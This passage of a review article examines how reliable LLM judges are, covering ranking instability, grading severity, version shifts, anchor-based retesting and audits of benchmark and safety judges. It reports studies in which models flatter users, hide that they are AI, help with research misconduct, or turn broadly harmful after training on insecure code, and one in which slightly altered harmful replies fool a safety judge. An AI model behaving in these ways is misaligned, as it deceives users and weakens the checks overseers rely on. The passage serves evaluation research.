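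More calls would not have solved this. Zhu and Zhang simulated designs with up to 748,000 calls, and none passed the test in 500 attempts. A third of the groups contained exact ties, which averaging more calls cannot put in a meaningful order.

The 78% reflects real instability, because identical requests sometimes produced different replies. It is also a strict measure, since a single swap among the ten solutions counts as a failure. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap of neighbours, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. The top solution stayed the same in 95% of cases, so a team that only needs the best solution would have a much more stable judge than a team that needs the full ranking.

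To find the cause, Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Runs on the same day agreed on 80.5% of full rankings and runs on different days on 80.0%, so the change of day added almost no disagreement. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Agreement was lower on one of those days, at 78%, and they could not have predicted this from the records.

Changing provider didn't remove the problem either. Same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across models from four providers. The researchers also ran an open model on their own server, using software designed to make results independent of batch size. Agreement was 98.7% when the server was otherwise idle and 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy load can therefore cause instability of this size, but the experiment can't show that it is the cause on commercial servers.

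The information returned with the replies did not help detect the changes. In the next-day test, every recorded field that might identify the model was the same for all 100 requests. OpenAI's replies include a "fingerprint" meant to identify the server's configuration, which took 19 different values in one day. Replies agreed 85% of the time when their fingerprints matched and 88% of the time when their fingerprints differed.

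One cause was in the prompting protocol. In an earlier version of the first test, the judge answered "A" or "B", and swapping which letter meant "correct" tended to reverse its rankings (a median correlation of −0.63). Zhu and Zhang fixed this by asking each question with both letter assignments and averaging the results.

The paper's main advice is to measure ordinary noise before setting a threshold. None of the four providers came close to the 99% threshold, and the 100 repeated requests that showed this cost about 0.30 yuan, or a few US cents. A team that needs a full ranking can combine several rankings into one. In the paper's simulation, two separate combinations of five rankings each were identical 98% of the time. The simulation assumes that the judge's rankings vary randomly around one stable order, which would not hold for tied solutions.

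### Severity and halo in essay grading

A judge can give almost the same score every time and still be much too strict. *Severity* is a rater's general tendency to give lower scores than other raters for the same work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity in 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP dataset. The other was withdrawn partway through. Each judge graded each of its essays at least three times at a temperature of 0.7.

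On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53, so comparing only correlations would have shown almost no difference between the judges. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and are an imperfect standard, but the 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend on them. On the English essays, the judges' severity varied by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by at most 1%.

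Severity also depends on the prompt. Rewording a Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from strict to lenient (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording an English one changed the order considerably (0.56).

*Halo* is the tendency to let an overall impression affect scores that should be separate, as when a teacher gives a well-argued essay extra marks for grammar. Sunkavalli measured it by removing the effects of essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty, then calculating how strongly the remaining errors on different criteria were correlated. When LLM judges and human raters graded the same essays with the same criteria, the judges showed less halo, with medians of 0.19 and 0.37 on two sets of essays, against 0.36 to 0.59 for the human raters. The judges' average was higher (0.26 against 0.15) only when the two groups graded different essays with different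 criteria, so the study gives no good evidence that judges show more halo than people. Asking for each criterion's score in a separate call roughly halved halo in the six cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

Sunkavalli also estimated how much of the variation in total scores came from each source. In this table, "question" means the exam question the students answered.

| Source | Variance | Share |
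|---|---|---|
| Question | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge × question | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated call | 1,877 | 7.8% |

By these figures, averaging repeated calls to the same judge helps little. If the first two rows count as real differences between essays, the dependability coefficient $\Phi$ for one call to one judge is 14,552/24,193, or 0.60. Three calls to the same judge raise it to 0.63 and ten calls to 0.65, but one call to each of three judges raises it to 0.82. Averaging across judges still doesn't remove the severity they share. Eleven of the 12 judges were stricter than the human raters, and the average of all 12 was about 88 points too low.

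At temperature zero, variance across repeated calls fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge, while average severity changed by at most 9 points. The scores were repeatable but not especially accurate. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters.

### When a new version replaces the old one

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays.

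| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its students' average score would fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. The direction of such shifts was unpredictable, even within the Sonnet family. The models all ran on Amazon's servers, so differences in how Amazon served them may account for part of the shifts. The provider also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so there are no Sonnet 4 scores for the English essays.

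Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show why a team should check more than the average score. They used old and new versions of three open models, with fixed weights, to score machine learning research proposals. They distinguish a shift in severity from a change in the order of the items and from a loss of resolution, where the scores no longer separate the items.

Mistral Small 3.2 scored proposals with much less resolution than its predecessor, giving 93% of them the same score. Of the proposals in its top 30%, 59% were not in its predecessor's top 30%. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still separated good proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, raising the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, but did not change the spread in the old version's scores.

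Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, so newer versions are not always stricter. In the side-by-side tests described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that newer versions are not reliably more accurate either.

Qwen's ranking of the proposals changed between versions, although Zhang and Yang describe the change as mainly a shift in severity, which a team could correct by adjusting the scores. Kendall's tau between two runs of the same version was 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen and Gemma, but between the old and new versions it was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma. A simple linear adjustment corrected Qwen's average but explained less than 8% of the differences between the two versions on individual proposals. A team could therefore use it to report an average, but not to choose which proposals to fund.

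### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge may reach the same verdict every time but give different reasons for it. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this on 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements. Four judges checked each text 90 times at temperature zero, answering yes-or-no questions and giving a reason for each answer. On average, verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

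Shergadwala compared the reasons by extracting the main number, quotation or claim from each one and grouping those with nearly the same meaning. *Reasoning stability* is the share of runs in the largest group, and it ranged from 19% to 99%. It was lowest for the question of whether a review had at most 200 words. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and answer "yes" both times.

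These counts were mostly wrong. A text has only one correct word count, so the share of runs that produced it can't exceed the largest group's share. If the grouping separated different counts, an average of at most 19% of the counts were right. The verdicts may still have been right for short texts, but such a judge can't be trusted on a text of 198 or 203 words. Shergadwala sensibly recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can check.

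Low reasoning stability is less worrying for matters of style. It was 35% for whether a career statement sounded "action-oriented", but the method counts it as instability if one run cites "lead" and another "transform", even though both could be good evidence. The study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it shows that a stable verdict can rest on unreliable reasons, but it doesn't measure how often the verdicts were wrong.

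### Why a wrong judge can pass

Suppose a judge passes item $i$ with probability $q_i$ on each independent call. Two calls then agree with probability

$$q_i^2 + (1-q_i)^2.$$

This formula doesn't take the correct verdict into account. If an item deserves to fail and the judge passes it 99% of the time, repeated calls agree 98% of the time and are nearly always wrong. A judge that passes everything agrees with itself perfectly. Mistral Small 3.2 comes close to this case because 93% of its scores are the same value, and two unrelated sets of scores with that same share on that value would match on at least 86% of items.

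Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because repeated calls alone can't distinguish an unreliable judge from items that are close to a tie.

### Anchor items and a schedule for retesting

If a product's scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. A team can tell which by keeping a fixed set of human-labeled answers, called *anchor items*, and having the current judge regrade them periodically. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors' scores, so if those scores move by more than ordinary noise, something in the judging instrument has changed.

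Li (2026, *Who Drifted*) warns against checking anchors with an ordinary significance test after every new score. In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so repeated testing makes at least one more likely. If the tests were independent, weekly testing would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

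Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. For one criterion and one direction of change, the stake starts at 1 and after $n$ anchor scores is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda_i(\bar g - g_i)\right],$$

where $g_i$ is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $\bar g$ is the average gap at the start, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected stake stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check it as often as it likes. With more criteria and both directions the threshold has to be higher, for example 200 for five criteria.

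Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The method correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. When the product alarm and the anchor alarm go off close together, the rule attributes the change to the judge, so it could at first miss a real decline in the product that happens at the same time.

A simpler option is a fixed number of weekly tests with a stricter threshold. At a significance level of 0.1% per test, the yearly risk of a false alarm is about 5%. For a single comparison at the usual 5% level, the number of anchors needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size $\delta$ is roughly

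$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the change in score from one run to the other. If $s$ is 50 points, detecting a 20-point shift takes about 50 anchors. The stricter weekly threshold requires about 2.2 times as many. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information. If 10% of them change between runs, detecting a 5-point shift in the pass rate takes about 310 anchors even at the 5% level.

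Sunkavalli's results fit this formula. Regrading 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

The following schedule is based on these results. It suits a judge that gives numerical scores and is tested on about 100 anchors taken from the kind of material it will grade, including some near the pass mark.

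| When | What to run | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | All anchors, three times on one day and once on another | Ordinary noise in verdicts, rankings and averages |
| Every week | The same anchors once, mixed in with normal work | Whether the average has shifted |
| Before changing the model, prompt or parser | All anchors, three times with the old instrument and three with the new | Spread first, then order, then average |
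| Every few months, and whenever the evaluated system changes | A new sample of current answers, with new human labels | Whether the judge's error rates still hold |

The weekly interval is a matter of judgment. It determines how many scores become doubtful when a check fails, so a team that makes important decisions every day should test more often. The team should also save the graded answers so it can regrade them.

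Zhang and Yang propose an order of checks before switching to a new version of a judge. They first reject the new version if more than half its scores have the same value or if it barely separates good anchors from flawed ones. If the old and new versions agree with each other on the ranking less than each agrees with itself when rerun, the team should keep the old version or regrade everything with the new one. If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scores. These thresholds are conventions, and the rule about identical scores doesn't work for pass-or-fail verdicts.

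A shift measured on anchors can also be larger or smaller than the shift on other items. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's anchors but by only 0.11 on other proposals. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on other proposals. If a check gives a borderline result, the team should regrade a larger sample of ordinary items before acting on it.

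Adjusting the scores after a change also has limits. In Sunkavalli's data, using 100 human-scored essays to correct each version removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average, but it did much less for individual students. Nova Lite put 57% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600 before correction and 26% afterward.

New human labels are still necessary because the judge's error rates can change when the evaluated system changes, even if its scores on the old anchors stay the same.

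## Audits of judges in published benchmarks and safety evaluations

Human labels, probe sets and repeated tests all take effort, and published evaluations vary in how many of these checks they include. Chehbouni and colleagues examined the reasons researchers give for using LLM judges. They read commonly cited papers, first across many applications and then more closely on text summarization, data annotation and safety, and noted which arguments recurred. They describe the review as qualitative and not exhaustive, and do not count how many papers made each argument. It shows which assumptions are influential, but not how often those assumptions lead to wrong results.

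### Four assumptions behind the use of judges

The first assumption is that an LLM judge can stand in for a human rater. Early papers supported it by showing that judges' scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the human ratings are often poor. They cite a survey of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found vague instructions and criteria that were defined inconsistently or not at all.

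The second assumption is that a model with strong general abilities will also be a capable evaluator. The review cites evidence that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. Judges can explain their verdicts, but researchers have mostly checked whether the explanations are coherent or stable, not whether they give the real reason for the verdict. In one study, small changes to harmful replies led a safety judge to label up to 100% of them harmless, though this was the worst case and not a typical error rate.

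The third assumption is that judges make evaluation scalable. The objection is that developers now use related models to write training data, reward a model during training and score the result, so an error in one step can carry over to the others.

The fourth assumption is that LLM judges are cheap. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges usually cost less than people, but object that researchers ignore effects such as crowd workers' lost income and the energy that large models use. These effects bear on whether to use a judge, and on validity in Messick's broad sense, but they aren't evidence that the judge's verdicts are inaccurate.

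The evidence against the first two assumptions most directly concerns accuracy. It comes from many studies of different judges, some several generations old. It is a reason to test a judge, but it can't show that a particular current judge fails.

### Does the verdict follow the rubric?

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) audited a single benchmark, Arena-Hard Auto, in detail. It has 500 difficult user questions, and a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Under their rubric, the judge compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, scoring all six from 1 to 5.

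If the judge follows the rubric, the five scores should largely predict the overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues call this *schematic adherence* and measure it with a regression,

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight the judge appears to give that criterion. They also fit a version with squares and products of the scores. Schematic adherence is the higher $R^2$ of the two, and the rest of the variance is unexplained.

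| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

The figure above 90% is for a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. Unreadable replies may also have contributed, because the code recorded them as ties. For the first two sets of models, in the settings without reasoning, 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores were ties of this kind, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. But random ties at that rate would lower an explained share of 74% to perhaps 50% or 60%, not to 10%.

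The prompt may also have lowered adherence, because it instructed the judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question. A judge that gave correctness more weight on a maths question and style more weight on a poem would be following instructions, but a regression with one set of weights would leave some of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. Fitting separate weights for each type of question would show how much of the unexplained variation comes from this. The study also had no human labels, so low adherence doesn't show whether the overall verdicts or the criterion scores are wrong.

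### Five criteria or one general quality

Scores on different criteria were also strongly correlated, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs when averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges can't separate the criteria, so the benchmark can't support claims about individual criteria.

Scores on different criteria may correlate strongly because good models are better at nearly everything. The first set of models in the audit ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and across such a range correctness, completeness and style really do rise together. Suppose each criterion score is the sum of general quality and an independent part specific to that criterion, with a variance of 1. If general quality has a variance of 15, two criteria correlate at 15/16, or 0.94. Among models of similar ability, where general quality might have a variance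 of 1, the same judge's scores would correlate at 0.50.

This defence is partly convincing, but it doesn't explain all the results. The audit found a similar collapse in a second set of models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not OPT-125M. If the defence were right, general quality would also drive the overall verdict, so the criteria would predict that verdict well. This is roughly true for GPT-4o-mini but not for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The rubric may also have contributed to the collapse, since it stated that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Matched probes could settle the question by changing one property, such as a single fact, and checking whether only the correctness score changes.

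Feuer and colleagues combine several such signs into a second measure, *psychometric validity*. For each criterion, they calculate three statistics:

- Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the criterion ranks models across questions. They rescale it so that 0.70 counts as 0 and 0.95 as 1.
- The cross-loading ratio compares how strongly the criterion is tied to its own underlying factor and to the next strongest one. A ratio of 1 counts as 0 and a ratio of 2 as 1.
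- The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within one criterion. A ratio of 0 counts as 1, and 0.85 or more counts as 0.

If $a$, $c$ and $h$ are the rescaled values and $\phi$ is the share of unreadable or missing scores, the criterion's validity is

$$V = (1-\phi)\left[\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2ch}{c+h}\right],$$

and the benchmark's validity is the average over the five criteria. For example, an alpha of 0.90, a cross-loading ratio of 1.5 and an HTMT of 0.51 give $a$ = 0.8, $c$ = 0.5 and $h$ = 0.4. With 10% of scores missing, $V$ is 0.56.

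The parts are more useful than the total because they show specific problems, such as GPT-3.5 giving no usable safety score in 33% of comparisons. Half of the total comes from alpha, which has the same limits as KR-20. Conciseness got a high validity score partly because the judges ignored it in their overall verdicts.

### What an Elo ranking leaves out

Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into a ranking with a method like the Elo ratings used in chess. It treats each verdict as a win or loss against the baseline, counts strong preferences three times, and fits a strength score for each model that predicts its chance of winning. After this conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance with the linear regression and 100% with the more complex one. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty behind an apparently stable ranking.

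The final ratings no longer show how many replies were unreadable or how loosely the verdicts followed the rubric. But the jump to a 100% fit is weak evidence of distortion. Each model's score in a ranking averages hundreds of verdicts, which removes most of their noise. The more complex regression also has 21 coefficients, so if it is fitted to one score for each of about a dozen models, it will match the scores perfectly whatever they are. A benchmark can keep its ranking and also publish the raw verdicts, the criterion scores and the share of unreadable replies.

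### Judge checks in three safety papers

Three papers from 2026 used LLM judges to measure safety or alignment and reported how they checked the judges. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models refuse to help with research misconduct, using requests that varied in how open they were about it. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured models' social behaviour, such as flattering users or failing to disclose that they are AI. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

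| | Meguimtsop and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Schreiber and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Responses checked | 1,000 | 90, then 180 more | 100 |
| Human labels per response | 3 | 2 | None in the methods section |
| Other judges | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Kappa, main judge and people | 0.86 | 0.71, then 0.65 | – |
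| Lowest kappa in any part | 0.55 (Covert requests) | 0.42 (deference) | – |

The annotators in the first two studies used the same criteria as the judge. Meguimtsop and colleagues state that their annotators worked independently, but neither paper mentions hiding from the annotators which model had written a response. In the EUDAIMONIA study, the annotators belonged to the research group.

The pooled kappa of 0.86 for SciIntBench overstates how well the judge agreed with humans on the misconduct requests, where agreement was 89% and kappa was about 0.77. The sample also included benign requests, which had their own judge prompt and pair of labels. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 36%. If the calculation had used two labels, with similar frequencies for judge and humans, chance agreement would have been at least 50%, so it must have counted all four labels together. The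 judge therefore got credit for never confusing the two kinds of request, a mistake its instructions already ruled out.

On the requests labelled Covert, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 78% of responses (kappa 0.55), and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better (kappa 0.53). But the two judges had a kappa of 0.85 with each other across all the Covert responses. The three people had a kappa of only 0.66 among themselves, so the task was hard, but the judges also seem to interpret these responses similarly to each other and differently from people. Comparing one judge with the other would not have revealed this difference. The paper's main result, that models failed to refuse 71.7% of the Most Covert requests, is better supported, since the judge's kappa with people was 0.91 on those requests.

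EUDAIMONIA shows the same pattern for flattery. People agreed with each other on 90% of responses (kappa 0.76), but the three judges' kappas with people were only 0.33 to 0.44. Across the full set of responses, the judges' kappas with each other were 0.68 to 0.82. The figures involving people are imprecise because they come from 20 responses, but the problem would have been missed without a separate check of each behaviour.

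Huang and colleagues revised their rubrics until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading. With the same rubrics, GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of responses for tactics that prolong a conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49%. The rankings of models barely changed between judges (rank correlations of at least 0.96), but the violation rates changed substantially. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate was 29% with the main judge and 41% with GPT-5.4. The rankings are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

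Schreiber and Goldstein's judge was highly repeatable, with identical scores in 94% of repeated gradings, but it agreed only moderately with the second judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63). This moderate agreement matters more for some claims than for others. On a scale from 0 to 10, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 to 4.4 points worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, a gap that ordinary judge noise is unlikely to produce. The paper also claims that stopping training early avoids the problem, based on checkpoints at which the judge found no significant difference. A judge that misses subtle harm would also find no difference, so human labels would be most useful on responses from those checkpoints.

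### Safety judges on unfamiliar responses

A judge validated on one kind of response may do worse on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on four models' responses to harmful requests, under several test conditions and across different kinds of harm. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

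Many of the judges had accuracies close to the 50% expected from guessing on a set of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. The paper gives the overall average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

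Moving the cutoff for "harmful" would not have solved the problem. On Llama's responses, the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.50. Using several judges didn't reliably help either, because on some types of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

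These accuracies don't apply to safety judges in general, because people rated only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded nearly all the easy cases. For example, a judge that correctly passes 9,600 plain refusals and gets half of 400 flagged responses right is 98% accurate overall but 50% accurate on the flagged ones. The second figure matters more to someone who wants to know how many flagged responses are truly harmful.

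The study reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are more plausible, since the paper also reports that the lowest rating was the most common. Responses were also labeled harmful if they showed willingness to comply, even if their information was false. A judge that defines harm as providing usable information would therefore disagree with some of these labels even when it applied its own definition correctly.

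### Picking the best of several answers

A judge that is good enough to compare models can still be poor at choosing between answers. In best-of-n selection, a system writes several answers to a question and shows the user the one the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores.

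Landesberg measures the value of the judge's choices by *recovery*:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}.$$

Recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picks.

The overall correlation of 0.47 is misleading because it mixes the ability to recognise which prompts tend to get good answers with the ability to rank answers to the same prompt. A judge with only the first ability will still correlate with the reference scores. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, and the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Given these figures, differences between answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

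Ties made the problem worse, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 67% of the time. In a test with pairs of answers, asking the judge directly which was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Some easy pairs inflated both recovery figures. But when Landesberg compared all four answers in pairs and accounted for the cost, pairwise judging did worse than single scores. A team that plans to choose among four answers should therefore test that exact procedure.

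Five other judges on 500 prompts also had lower correlations within prompts than overall.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The mix of answers also affects the results. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart. Rescaling the judges' scores to match the reference scores improved the overall correlation but not recovery, because rescaling doesn't change which answer ranks first.

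Landesberg accepted the reference scores from an earlier project, so these results depend on their accuracy. If a language model assigned the scores, GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect preferences it shares with that model. The argument about the two kinds of correlation doesn't depend on this.

### Judges that help build what they score

A judge can overstate the quality of results that it helped select. In information retrieval, the study of search systems, this happens when a model chooses which pages to show and later grades their relevance. Suppose a judge's score is a page's true relevance plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the system shows the highest-scoring of four pages. On average, that page scores 1.46 points above a random one, but its true relevance is only 0.73 points higher. The other half of the gap is error, because selection favours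 pages that the judge scored too high. A second judge with independent errors would give the correct gap of 0.73 on average. If it shared half of the first judge's error variance, it would give 1.09.

Chehbouni and colleagues describe research on *preference leakage*, in which a judge favours a model because its training data came from a model related to the judge. The effect is stronger when the judge and the model that generated the data are more closely related.

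A judge can also influence which questions enter a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 helped decide which user messages to keep in EUDAIMONIA, and it approved rewritten messages only if it found a violation in a model's reply. If it wrongly treats a harmless phrase as flattery, messages that draw out that phrase are more likely to enter the benchmark, and it will repeat the mistake when it scores new models. Huang and colleagues rescored all the responses with two other judges, which tests the scoring but not the selection, because the messages that the first judge rejected are still missing. Testing the selection would require people or an unrelated judge to choose messages from the original pool.
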